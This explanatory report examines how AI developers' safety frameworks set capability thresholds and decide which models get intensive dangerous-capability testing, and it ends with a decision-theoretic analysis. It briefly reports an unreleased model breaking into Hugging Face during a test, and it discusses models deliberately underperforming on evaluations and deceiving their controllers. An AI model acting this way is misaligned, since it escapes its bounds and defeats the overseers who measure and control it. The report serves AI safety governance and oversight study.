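# Concentrating dangerous-capability testing on AI models and domains near safety thresholds

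## Capability thresholds and the tests that check them

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. Anthropic issued its framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months, according to Anthropic (2026). James Zhang (2026) reports in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that twelve developers had published frameworks by April 2026. The frameworks were voluntary at first, but California, New York and the European Union have started to require frontier developers to write and publish them.

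Developers set separate thresholds for each risk domain, meaning an area of possible severe harm. Nearly all the frameworks in James Zhang's survey cover cyberattack and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes practice among its member developers in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) and adds autonomous AI research as a third common domain. Some developers also assess whether a model could deceive the people who control it.

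### One threshold in full

The most common threshold in this field concerns weapons that already exist. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July 2026 applies it to AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages", and to deploy them. Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. The definition includes no number, so someone has to judge how much help is significant.

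Anthropic has committed to maintaining a set of protections for models past this threshold, which it first activated in May 2025. Classifiers, separate programs that monitor the model's inputs and outputs, block dangerous content, though vetted users can be exempted. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers, and it maintains security controls against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

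A single domain can have more than one threshold. Anthropic has a higher threshold for novel weapons, which a model reaches when it can replace the few specialists whose expertise is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that its Mythos 5.1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon but did not reach the higher threshold.

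Anthropic has changed how much depends on judging whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that under the first version of the policy, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed deployment if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if it had passed one and the safeguards were ready. Since February 2026, the company has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. It also concedes that it cannot specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

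Nobody can test the weapons threshold directly, since that would mean asking science graduates to build a weapon. Developers instead use three kinds of indirect test.

### Automated assessments

In an automated assessment, the model answers multiple-choice questions, responds to open-ended prompts or uses software tools to work through a multi-step task, with little human oversight. James Zhang gives two examples from biology. LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on skills such as reading the literature, interpreting figures and manipulating DNA sequences. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions on practical virology lab work, written by virologists with doctorates.

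Most of the expense of a question-based test comes from creating it. METR (2026), a research nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities, estimates that the virology test cost about $0.4 million to create and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. A developer can then run the same questions on each new model, and the Frontier Model Forum estimates that an assessment made up mostly of such tests takes days.

Low scores on dangerous-capability tests are easier to interpret than high ones. If a new model does consistently worse on biology questions than an older one that the developer has already judged safe, there is little reason to think it more dangerous. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but experts had written the questions in technical vocabulary, and a beginner would not know to ask them. By February 2026,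 Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. It could no longer use these tests to argue strongly that the risk was low, but it did not think they were strong evidence that the risk was high.

Harder questions can restore some of the lost information, but they take expert time. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one attempt, reported in the test results OpenAI published with its GPT-6.2 Astra model. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics to check whether the model could predict which hypotheses an experiment would support. The test is small, and it becomes less useful once the results are public.

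### Expert red-teaming

In red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model over a long exchange. They might ask it to plan an experiment or to tell a promising idea from a poor one, and they judge its answers. They can also follow up on a half-right answer, which a fixed list of questions does not allow. After red-teaming its Claude Opus 4.6 model, Anthropic came to see it as multiplying a researcher's effort without producing truly novel insights, a more specific conclusion than a multiple-choice score could have supported.

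The weakness of expert red-teaming is that the results depend on which experts take part and what they have to work with. The groups can be very small. *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's test results for its Mythos Preview model, lists two experts for the chemical red-teaming. Yet in an independent review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR found that most of Anthropic's case on novel weapons depended on red-teaming in which models failed to show strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance.

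When a model is approaching a threshold, the Frontier Model Forum allows a few days to a couple of weeks for an assessment that combines automated tests, manual tests and expert review. Unexpected findings add to that time.

### Uplift trials

An uplift trial measures how much access to AI increases what people can do. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines uplift this way for safety research. One group does a task with a model, a comparable group does it without, and the difference in their results is the model's contribution. Of the three kinds of test, this comes closest to the wording of the weapons threshold, which is about help given to people.

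*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off.

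Four of the 77 people who could use AI models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who could not. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, and after pooling all the data, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with either a small reduction in success or a doubling. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40% in the two groups. Because so few people completed the tasks, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

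All this cost $1.9 million, by METR's account, and occupied four people for more than a year. Trials done on a computer take fewer resources. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices answered hard biology questions and did coding tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone. This is a large effect on written and computational work, but it doesn't show what the same people could do in a laboratory.

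### Why a result is a lower bound

Elicitation means bringing out what a model can do through better prompts, tools such as web search, or fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). Developers often test a version they have trained to refuse less, because refusals hide knowledge that a determined user might reach by other means. They also look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming.

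A test result is a lower bound on capability, however thorough the testing, because a failure may only mean that nobody found the right approach. Zhang and colleagues saw this gap directly when models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image, though a photograph of an ailing cell culture is an obvious thing to ask about. The developer's tests also come before release, so they can't reflect the improvements outsiders make to their prompts and tools for months afterwards.

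David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal danger but "cannot show that [an AI system] is safe". This is logically right, but in practice it is somewhat reassuring if a model does badly on dangerous-capability tests even when testers try hard to draw out its abilities, provided they leave a margin for the better performance others may later get from it.

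The lower bound also holds only for the task tested. A high exam score can overstate how much a model would help a novice, particularly if the questions have leaked into its training data. Weak results can also come from the model itself, not only from poor elicitation. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) reviewed the transcripts of the laboratory trial and found that the mid-2025 models frequently gave incorrect advice, which explained some of the shortfall. Newer models gave better answers.

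### Sensitivity and specificity

A developer that cannot afford to assess every model intensively usually uses a screen to decide which ones to assess. A screen is a cheap, mostly automated test, while an intensive assessment is expert red-teaming, an uplift trial or an evaluation by outsiders. Two numbers describe a screen's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of models at or over the threshold that the screen flags, and specificity is the share of models below the threshold that it clears. The table shows an invented example with 100 models, ten of them over the threshold.

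| | Over the threshold (10) | Under the threshold (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Screen flags the model | 9 | 18 |
| Screen clears the model | 1 | 72 |
| | Sensitivity: 9 of 10, or 90% | Specificity: 72 of 90, or 80% |

With this screen, the developer runs 27 intensive assessments instead of 100 and misses one dangerous model. If it sets a lower score as the trigger, it will miss fewer dangerous models but waste more effort on false alarms. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may prefer a lower trigger, since a missed capability does more damage than an unnecessary test. But when nearly every new model passes the biology questions, a screen built from them flags nearly every model, so its specificity falls towards zero and it saves almost no work.

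### Too many models for the experts

The number of intensive assessments needed grows with the number of models multiplied by the number of domains, and both people and time are short. METR counted four launches of new frontier models while the laboratory trial was running, and estimates that developers have days or a few weeks between the end of training and a planned release. It considers talent, especially people who can organise such a study, a tighter constraint than money. A developer that released four models a year and ran a separate trial for each in four domains would need sixteen trials, or more than sixty person-years of work if each took as much work as the first. The actual total would be lower, because later trials should go faster and one trial can cover several models, but the work would still not fit between training and release.

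Shorter outside evaluations can just fit before a model's release, as SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows for one model in one domain. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, got access on 26 October 2026, delivered preliminary findings four days later and its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. SecureBio found that an early variant, with its external classifiers off, rarely refused one class of dangerous request, and OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused all such requests.

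Testing more often does not solve the problem, because it leaves the same staff less time to test thoroughly. Anthropic at first required a comprehensive assessment after every three months of accumulated improvements to a model. It extended the interval to six months in October 2024, after finding that the shorter interval led its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and over developing better methods.

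Most frameworks handle the shortage by screening, then concentrating intensive assessment on the models and domains that look close to a threshold. This approach is disputed. Some argue that testing should go wherever a result could change a decision, which is usually near a threshold. Others want a baseline of testing in every risk domain, however far from a threshold models are believed to be. A third group is more concerned with who does the targeting, and wants outsiders to judge which models are near a threshold. A fourth view is that developers should treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless they can rule that out.

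## How developers' frameworks divide testing into two stages

Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed rules for deciding which models get an intensive assessment. Both start with a check that takes few resources. From October 2024 to February 2026, Anthropic first checked whether a model was much more capable than the last one it had fully tested. OpenAI runs automated tests to check whether a model may have reached a capability threshold. Because these checks measure different things, they would miss different models.

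Most developers say when they will test their models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing and frequency of evaluations among the features these policies share, and gives testing before deployment, during training and after deployment as examples. How much testing happens at each point depends on each company's procedure.

### Anthropic's preliminary assessment

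Versions 2.0 to 2.2 of Anthropic's policy began with a preliminary assessment, which Anthropic could run on a new model or on an existing one. It was looking for models "notably more capable" than the last model to go through a comprehensive assessment. A model met that description if at least one of these was true:

- It did notably better on automated tests in risk-relevant domains, which Anthropic defined as a gain of 4x or more in effective compute.
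- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated.

Anthropic counted the six months on the calendar because it had no metric for how much such improvements add. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who puts the policy into practice, could also call for a comprehensive assessment at their discretion. Under the policy, "no further testing is necessary" for a model below the "notably more capable" standard.

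Small improvements still added up under this rule because Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had fully tested, not the last one it had released. Suppose a company fully tests one model and then trains a second with 2.5 times its effective compute. The second model doesn't need a full assessment. If a third model has twice the effective compute of the second, it has 5 times that of the tested model, so it needs a full assessment.

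The preliminary assessment covered every risk domain at once, so a model that stayed under the standard did not need full testing for either biological weapons or automated AI research. The standard was also the same however close the last model had come to a threshold, so even a model just under one could have a successor almost 4x larger before the next full assessment. Anthropic addressed this in a footnote saying that if a model was "just barely below the threshold", the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than 4x until the stronger safeguards were ready.

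### Effective compute

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. It is a poor guide to capability when training methods are improving, because a better method produces a more capable model from the same amount of calculation. Effective compute corrects for this. Under Anthropic's definition, a model has K times the effective compute of a baseline model if it performs as well on the relevant tasks as the baseline would have with K times the training compute.

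Let C be the training compute of the baseline model, and let f(c) be the score of a model built by the baseline's method with training compute c. If a new model scores s, its gain in effective compute is the number K for which f(KC) = s. A developer that doubles its training compute and finds a method twice as efficient has a gain of 4x.

Suppose the baseline model scores 50, and earlier experiments suggest that each doubling of training compute adds five points. A new model that scores 61 is 11 points ahead, or 2.2 doublings, so K is about 4.6 and the model needs a full assessment. A one-point error in the score would change K by only about 15%. But if the baseline scores 95 and each doubling adds half a point, the same error changes K by a factor of four, which could trigger or cancel a full assessment by itself. The measure therefore requires tests on which models are still improving steadily.

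Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, on a weighted set of data relevant to its thresholds, such as coding and science. It called this an open research question and said it might replace the metric. But pretraining is no longer the only source of large gains. In its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI said advances in reasoning let it release better models more often, with less training than before. A measurement taken in pretraining would miss gains from later stages, and Anthropic would then have had to rely on the six-month limit or the officer's discretion.

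### What a full assessment involved

In a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach any relevant threshold, barring surprising advances in techniques that a moderately resourced group could use on it after training. Anthropic set out four parts:

1. Map the threats. Anthropic had to make a compelling case that it had identified the most likely and most consequential routes to harm, and that it was not leaving a route with substantial risk untested.
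2. Run evaluations. These had to provide strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and Anthropic had to check that poor results came from the model and not from the design of the test.
3. Try to draw the capability out. Researchers had to fail to get sufficiently useful results even with resources like those of a realistic attacker and a model without safety training.
4. Forecast. Staff made informal estimates of how far further training and elicitation would improve the results before the next full round.

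The forecast was necessary because, under the first stage, a full assessment might have to justify up to six months of releases. It was not enough for the model to be below the threshold on the day of the test. Anthropic acknowledged that future improvements were very difficult to estimate. It aimed to finish testing and make a decision within about a month of a model reaching the "notably more capable" standard.

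Anthropic's comprehensive assessment included a further screen for one domain, automated AI research. The lower of the two thresholds in this domain was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic would treat both thresholds as ruled out if a model could not yet do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours. It would start testing for the full threshold only when models reached this checkpoint. This reasoning holds as long as any model that can do a researcher's job can also do a few hours of programming, which seems a safe assumption. Biological weapons have no equally obvious checkpoint.

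Anthropic put the results in a Capability Report, where it had to argue that the model was sufficiently far from the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read the report and made the decision. If they chose to deploy the model, they first shared the report with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the board's members. If Anthropic could not make the case, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold by applying stronger safeguards and running a follow-up assessment against the next threshold up.

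### The rules that Anthropic had found hard to keep

Version 1 of the policy had stricter written requirements. It specified evaluations in advance, set aside 1% of compute for elicitation, and required a buffer of 6x effective compute between a model that passed and the threshold. Since the policy called for a full test at every 4x increase in effective compute, a reliable 6x buffer would prevent a model from crossing the threshold through scaling between tests.

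In October 2024, Anthropic reported several lapses in its own testing. It had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some of them lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, staff had relied on observation and rough predictions instead of designing the tests to establish the 6x buffer, because existing techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

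The missing buffer matters more than the three days because a rule that exempts models from testing depends on an assumption about how fast they approach a threshold. Anthropic could not produce the number its rule required. Version 2 dropped the 6x figure and asked for informal forecasts. It also replaced the prespecified evaluations with the general argument described above, because Anthropic thought fixed tests could miss new risks or raise alarms too early, and because its most accurate tests kept changing.

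### Anthropic's periodic risk reports

By early 2026, it had become harder to argue that a model was far from a threshold. Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached the lower threshold for automated AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold.

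Version 3 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, extends that approach. Anthropic said it had found capability levels set in advance "far more ambiguous" than it had anticipated. The new version replaces the preliminary and comprehensive assessments with a risk report, published every three to six months, describing what Anthropic's models can do, what safeguards they have and how much risk remains.

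Under version 3.4, each report covers every model publicly available on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic must also include models it uses only internally if it decides that they pose significantly greater risks of serious misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The report must include evaluation results for each model, although Anthropic can analyse similar models together.

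Two events trigger an analysis outside this schedule. One is the public release of a model that Anthropic judges "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public. The other is a finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of the kinds just mentioned, after which the company has 30 days to publish its analysis. Anthropic has not replaced the 4x test with another numerical threshold, so it decides for itself what counts as "significantly".

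With these changes, falling short of the trigger matters less. Under version 2, Anthropic could skip the comprehensive assessment for a model that was not notably more capable. Under version 3, it must include such a model in its regular reports for as long as the model is publicly released, so the analysis is delayed by at most about six months. However, Anthropic now commits mainly to explaining the risk. It promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, including through capability evaluations, but the policy no longer lists what a thorough assessment must show.

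Anthropic's own experts draft the report and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still approve the result, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Both bodies must explicitly approve a decision to proceed if it depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models would pose the risk anyway. At least 200 employees see the unredacted text. GovAI values the transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

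### OpenAI's scalable evaluations and deep dives

Since April 2025, OpenAI has divided its capability tests into automated "scalable evaluations" and intensive assessments it calls "deep dives". It made the change because it was releasing models more often and wanted tests that could keep up.

Before any test, OpenAI decides whether a release is within the framework's scope. It covers any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold whose risks the company has not already addressed in a Safeguards Report, the document that records how its protections reduce a particular risk. OpenAI gives these examples:

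- every frontier model it plans to release externally
- any agentic system, meaning one that carries out tasks by itself, that substantially advances the frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff will use it
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights
- a minor update or a distilled model (a model trained to imitate another) that turns out to be unexpectedly capable.

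OpenAI saves a lot of work by referring to an existing Safeguards Report. Once it has protections for models that can help a novice make a known biological weapon, it gains little from proving that the next model can do so too. It can concentrate on the next threshold, which concerns novel weapons and models that complete the whole process without human intervention.

A second exemption covers models that OpenAI derives from one it has already judged to be below its "High" threshold, the lower of its two levels. If OpenAI distils such a model, fine-tunes it or stores its weights at lower precision, the result will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to think its capability has increased significantly. This is reasonable for a compressed copy, but less clearly so for a fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning is often meant to make a model better at something.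 Without a test, OpenAI would need some other reason to suspect that a dangerous skill had improved. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, settles unclear cases.

Every model within the scope then goes through the full set of scalable evaluations before deployment, which measure proxies for a capability threshold. In biology, for example, they test whether a model can supply critical information at five stages of making a weapon, from the initial idea to the weapon's release. Each evaluation has an indicative threshold, a score that OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. Testers use the model's most powerful settings and a version that almost never refuses.

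OpenAI also screens within a domain. It treats biological and chemical weapons as a single category, prioritizes biological tests because biological weapons could do more harm, and uses the results as indicators for the whole category. These tests could miss a model that became dangerous in chemistry before biology.

If a model deliberately underperformed, its automated scores would be useless for screening. OpenAI lists this as a research subject and plans either to find a way to elicit the model's real ability or to assume a conservative upper bound on what it could have scored.

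### What happens after the automated tests

Staff compile the scores in a Capabilities Report and submit it to the Safety Advisory Group, along with any observations that affect how to read them. OpenAI gives the group three main options:

1. It can determine that the model has crossed the capability threshold and recommend the corresponding safeguards.
2. It can determine that the model has not crossed it and recommend no further action, if the scores stayed below the indicative thresholds.
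3. It can ask for a deep dive if it needs more evidence.

An indicative threshold therefore does not by itself determine OpenAI's next step. The group can skip the deep dive after a high score and go straight to stronger safeguards, and it may stop after a low score but does not have to. It is supposed to consider all the available evidence, including how sound the tests are.

OpenAI introduces deep dives as periodic checks that validate the scalable evaluations, but its procedure sets no schedule for them. Validation would require deep dives on some low-scoring models, to find any dangerous ones that the automated tests had cleared. If the group requests a deep dive only when the scores leave it in doubt, OpenAI will learn about the tests' false alarms but very little about the dangerous models they missed.

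The advisory group makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a designee), which makes the decisions. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group's participation. A committee of the board can review a decision, and the board can reverse it. If OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants deeper testing, it brings in outside evaluators, but only when such testing is "available and feasible".

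OpenAI followed roughly this sequence with its Astra model in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that internal evaluations and expert assessments could not rule out that Astra had reached the higher, "Critical" threshold for cyberattack, and that outside testing would follow.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because it no longer suited the systems the company was building. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI made the decision because of the finding about Astra and because an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

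The underestimate matters for any two-stage scheme because OpenAI had skipped a precaution based on a mistaken belief about capability. In response, it now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on models at least as capable as its earlier Sol model. Constantin estimates that the monitoring requires about 20% more computation.

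OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by early December 2026. Its *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, still classified the model under the existing framework. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, said the company was working on a framework to codify its new practices. It also argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, arranges safeguards by stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse once the public has access.

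If OpenAI writes these ideas into the new framework, the main trigger for an assessment will move from a model's release to its training. That would close a gap in the 2025 procedure, under which OpenAI runs the full set of automated tests before deployment and assesses a model earlier only if its forecasts suggest a severe risk during development. OpenAI would also have to test more often, which would increase the need for a first stage that uses few resources.

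In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document with a similar name, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. It does not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, described screening tests called "early warning evaluations", with a pass mark low enough to flag a model that might reach a capability threshold before the next round of tests. The company aimed to run them after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. When a model passes the mark, which later versions of the framework call an alert threshold, the company draws up a response plan.

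An alert is thus an early warning, which a model can set off while still below the capability threshold. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind judged that the model had not reached the capability threshold, and responded to the alert by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on safeguards. The company's margin has the same weakness as Anthropic's old 6x buffer, because someone has to predict how much a model could improve between rounds of testing.

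Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, published in February 2025, first screens models for general ability. Its "leading indicator assessment" uses benchmarks of skills such as scientific reasoning, planning and advanced software engineering, which Microsoft regards as precursors of dangerous capabilities. Models at the frontier of general ability go on to a "deeper capability assessment", which rates each dangerous capability as low, medium, high or critical. General benchmarks are cheap and widely available, and a developer whose models are well behind the leaders can use them instead of building its own weapons tests. They would miss a model with modest general ability but specialised training in, for example, virology.

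### How the procedures compare

Each of these screens depends on a different assumption. Version 2 of Anthropic's framework relied on the last full assessment being right and on danger growing with general capability. An error in that assessment could persist for up to six months, because later models inherited its conclusion. OpenAI runs a fresh set of tests on every model within its scope, so a mistake about one model need not carry over to the next. But if the tests can't detect a particular danger, they will miss it in every new model. Microsoft's first stage depends on dangerous skills not advancing faster than general ones.

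The table gives Google DeepMind's testing intervals as of 2024 and Microsoft's procedure as of 2025.

| Framework | What triggers the first stage | What the first stage measures | What a low result allows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 | New or existing models, as needed | Change since the last fully tested model: 4x effective compute or six months of elicitation gains | No further testing | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, after a full assessment |
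| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Public release, or a finding about an internal model | Whether the model is significantly more capable, or poses significantly greater risks, than those already analysed | Wait for the next regular risk report, if the report covers the model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold not already addressed | Automated proxies, compared with indicative thresholds | No deep dive, if the Safety Advisory Group agrees | OpenAI's leadership, on the group's advice |
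| Google DeepMind | 6x effective compute or three months of fine-tuning progress | Whether the model could reach a threshold before the next tests | No response plan until the next round | The company |
| Microsoft | Development of its most capable models | General abilities that may precede dangerous ones | No deeper capability assessment | The company |

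## The view that testing should go where a result could change a decision

Every procedure in the table above allows a developer to release some models without an intensive assessment. The best defence of this practice is that a test helps only if at least one possible result would change what the developer does next. If a developer would release a weak model without extra safeguards regardless of what an uplift trial found, the trial wastes its experts' time. That time would be better spent on a model or domain where the result could affect the decision.

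The Frontier Model Forum comes close to stating this view as industry practice. It bases the depth of testing mainly on how near a model might be to a threshold and how well automated scores carry over to the real world. If a model seems far from a threshold, the Forum accepts a modest rise in scores without an in-depth assessment, because even a large measurement error would not bring the model close. It also doubts that uplift trials would be feasible, "or even insightful", for every model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls for "proportional" risk governance on similar grounds, but it applies the word mainly to safeguards, with the strictest going to the models that pose the greatest risk.

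Extra tests have a drawback even when they take little time or money to run. *From More to Better* (2026), a paper on how companies evaluate digital products, points out that each new evaluation makes the results harder to interpret as a whole. It concludes that every evaluation should have a clear role in decision-making.

In decision theory, a test's value of information is the expected cost of the best choice someone could make without the test, minus the expected cost if they can see the result before choosing. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, credit the general definition to David Blackwell (1953) and to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer (1961). The engineer Ronald Howard developed the idea as "information value theory" in 1966. Zhang and Esposito apply it to a company whose AI agent conducts job interviews. They show that if the company cannot change its repairs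 in response to an evaluation, the evaluation is worth nothing, however large the sample, and the company loses the money it paid for the evaluation.

### The decision point

Suppose a developer has one model and one capability threshold. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. Assume that extra safeguards cost C and prevent all the harm. If the model has crossed the threshold and the developer releases it without the safeguards, the average loss is L, which is larger than C.

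With safeguards, the developer pays C whether or not the model has crossed the threshold. Without them, it expects to lose pL. Safeguards are therefore worth having when pL is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L, so C/L is the decision point. *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, from the European weather centre ECMWF, advises forecast users to follow the same rule and take protective action whenever the probability of bad weather exceeds C/L.

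If safeguards cost 1 unit and crossing the threshold without them causes a loss of 100, the decision point is a 1% probability of crossing. If the loss is 1,000, the decision point is 0.1%.

### What a perfect test is worth

With a test that is never wrong, the developer pays for safeguards only if the model has crossed, so its expected cost is pC. The value of the test is the saving compared with the best choice it could have made without one:

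- Below the decision point, the developer would have gone without safeguards and expected to lose pL. The test saves pL − pC, or p(L − C).
- Above the decision point, it would have paid C for safeguards. The test saves C − pC, or (1 − p)C.

A perfect test saves the most when p is at the decision point, and less as p moves away from it in either direction. With C = 1 and L = 100, the test saves 0.01 × 99 = 0.99 at the decision point, where p is 1%. When p is 0.1%, it saves 0.001 × 99 = 0.099, a tenth as much. When p is 50%, it saves 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, because half the time it would show that the developer doesn't need the safeguards.

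### What a real test is worth

Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 0.8, so it flags 80% of models that have crossed the threshold, and a specificity of 0.95, so it clears 95% of those that haven't. A developer that follows the result incurs C whenever the test flags the model and L whenever the test clears a model that has crossed the threshold.

When p is 1%, the test correctly flags a model 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.8% of the time and raises a false alarm 0.99 × 0.05 = 4.95% of the time. The developer therefore buys safeguards 5.75% of the time, at an expected cost of 0.0575. The test misses a crossing 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.2% of the time, at an expected cost of 0.2. The total expected cost is 0.2575. Without the test, it would be 1 whether or not the developer bought safeguards, so the test is worth about 0.74.

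When p is 0.1%, the expected loss is about 0.051 from safeguards and 0.02 from missed crossings, for a total of 0.071. Without the test, the developer would have released the model without safeguards, with an expected loss of 0.1. The test therefore reduces the expected loss by about 0.03.

If the model is as likely as not to have crossed the threshold, the developer would buy the safeguards without a test, so testing can help only if a negative result would justify dropping them. After a negative result, the probability that the model has crossed is still 0.1/(0.1 + 0.475), or about 17%. This is far above 1%, so the developer should keep the safeguards whatever the result, and the test has no value. It would need a sensitivity above 99% to be useful here.

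| Probability of having crossed | Best choice without a test | Value of a perfect test | Value of the real test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | No safeguards | 0.099 | 0.03 |
| 1% | Either | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| 3% | Safeguards | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| 5% | Safeguards | 0.95 | 0 |
| 50% | Safeguards | 0.50 | 0 |

CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research partnership, notes that a forecast is most valuable to a user whose C/L equals the base rate of the event. For that user, the forecast provides a share of the value of perfect information equal to its hit rate minus its false-alarm rate. Here that share is 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75, and 0.75 × 0.99 is about 0.74, which matches the figure at the peak.

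Doctors have used this reasoning for decades. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, divided the possible probabilities of a disease into three ranges. If the probability is low, the doctor should neither test nor treat. If it is high, the doctor should treat without testing. A test is worth doing only in between. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, give equations for the two limits. With sensitivity Se and specificity Sp, and rewritten in terms of C and L, they are:

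- lower limit = (1 − Sp)C / [(1 − Sp)C + Se(L − C)] = 0.05/79.25, or about 0.06%
- upper limit = Sp × C / [Sp × C + (1 − Se)(L − C)] = 0.95/20.75, or about 4.6%.

These limits assume that the test is free. de Rooij and colleagues caution that a costly or harmful test may not be worth doing even between the limits, particularly just above the lower one. If the test in the example costs half as much as the safeguards, it is worth running only when p is between about 0.7% and 2.2%. If it costs a hundredth as much, the range is about 0.08% to 4.5%. This is a good economic reason for testing in two stages, since a developer can afford to run cheap tests on many models, but an expensive test is worth its price only fairly close to the decision point.

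### What "near" should mean

When harm would be large, testing is most valuable for models whose chance of having crossed the threshold is far below 50%. The phrase "near the threshold" can obscure this, because it suggests a model that may well have crossed. In the example, the decision point is a 1% chance of having crossed, so a model with a 50% chance is well past it. Version 2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to show that a model was "unlikely" to reach a threshold. Most people would call a 10% chance unlikely, but it is ten times the decision point in the example.

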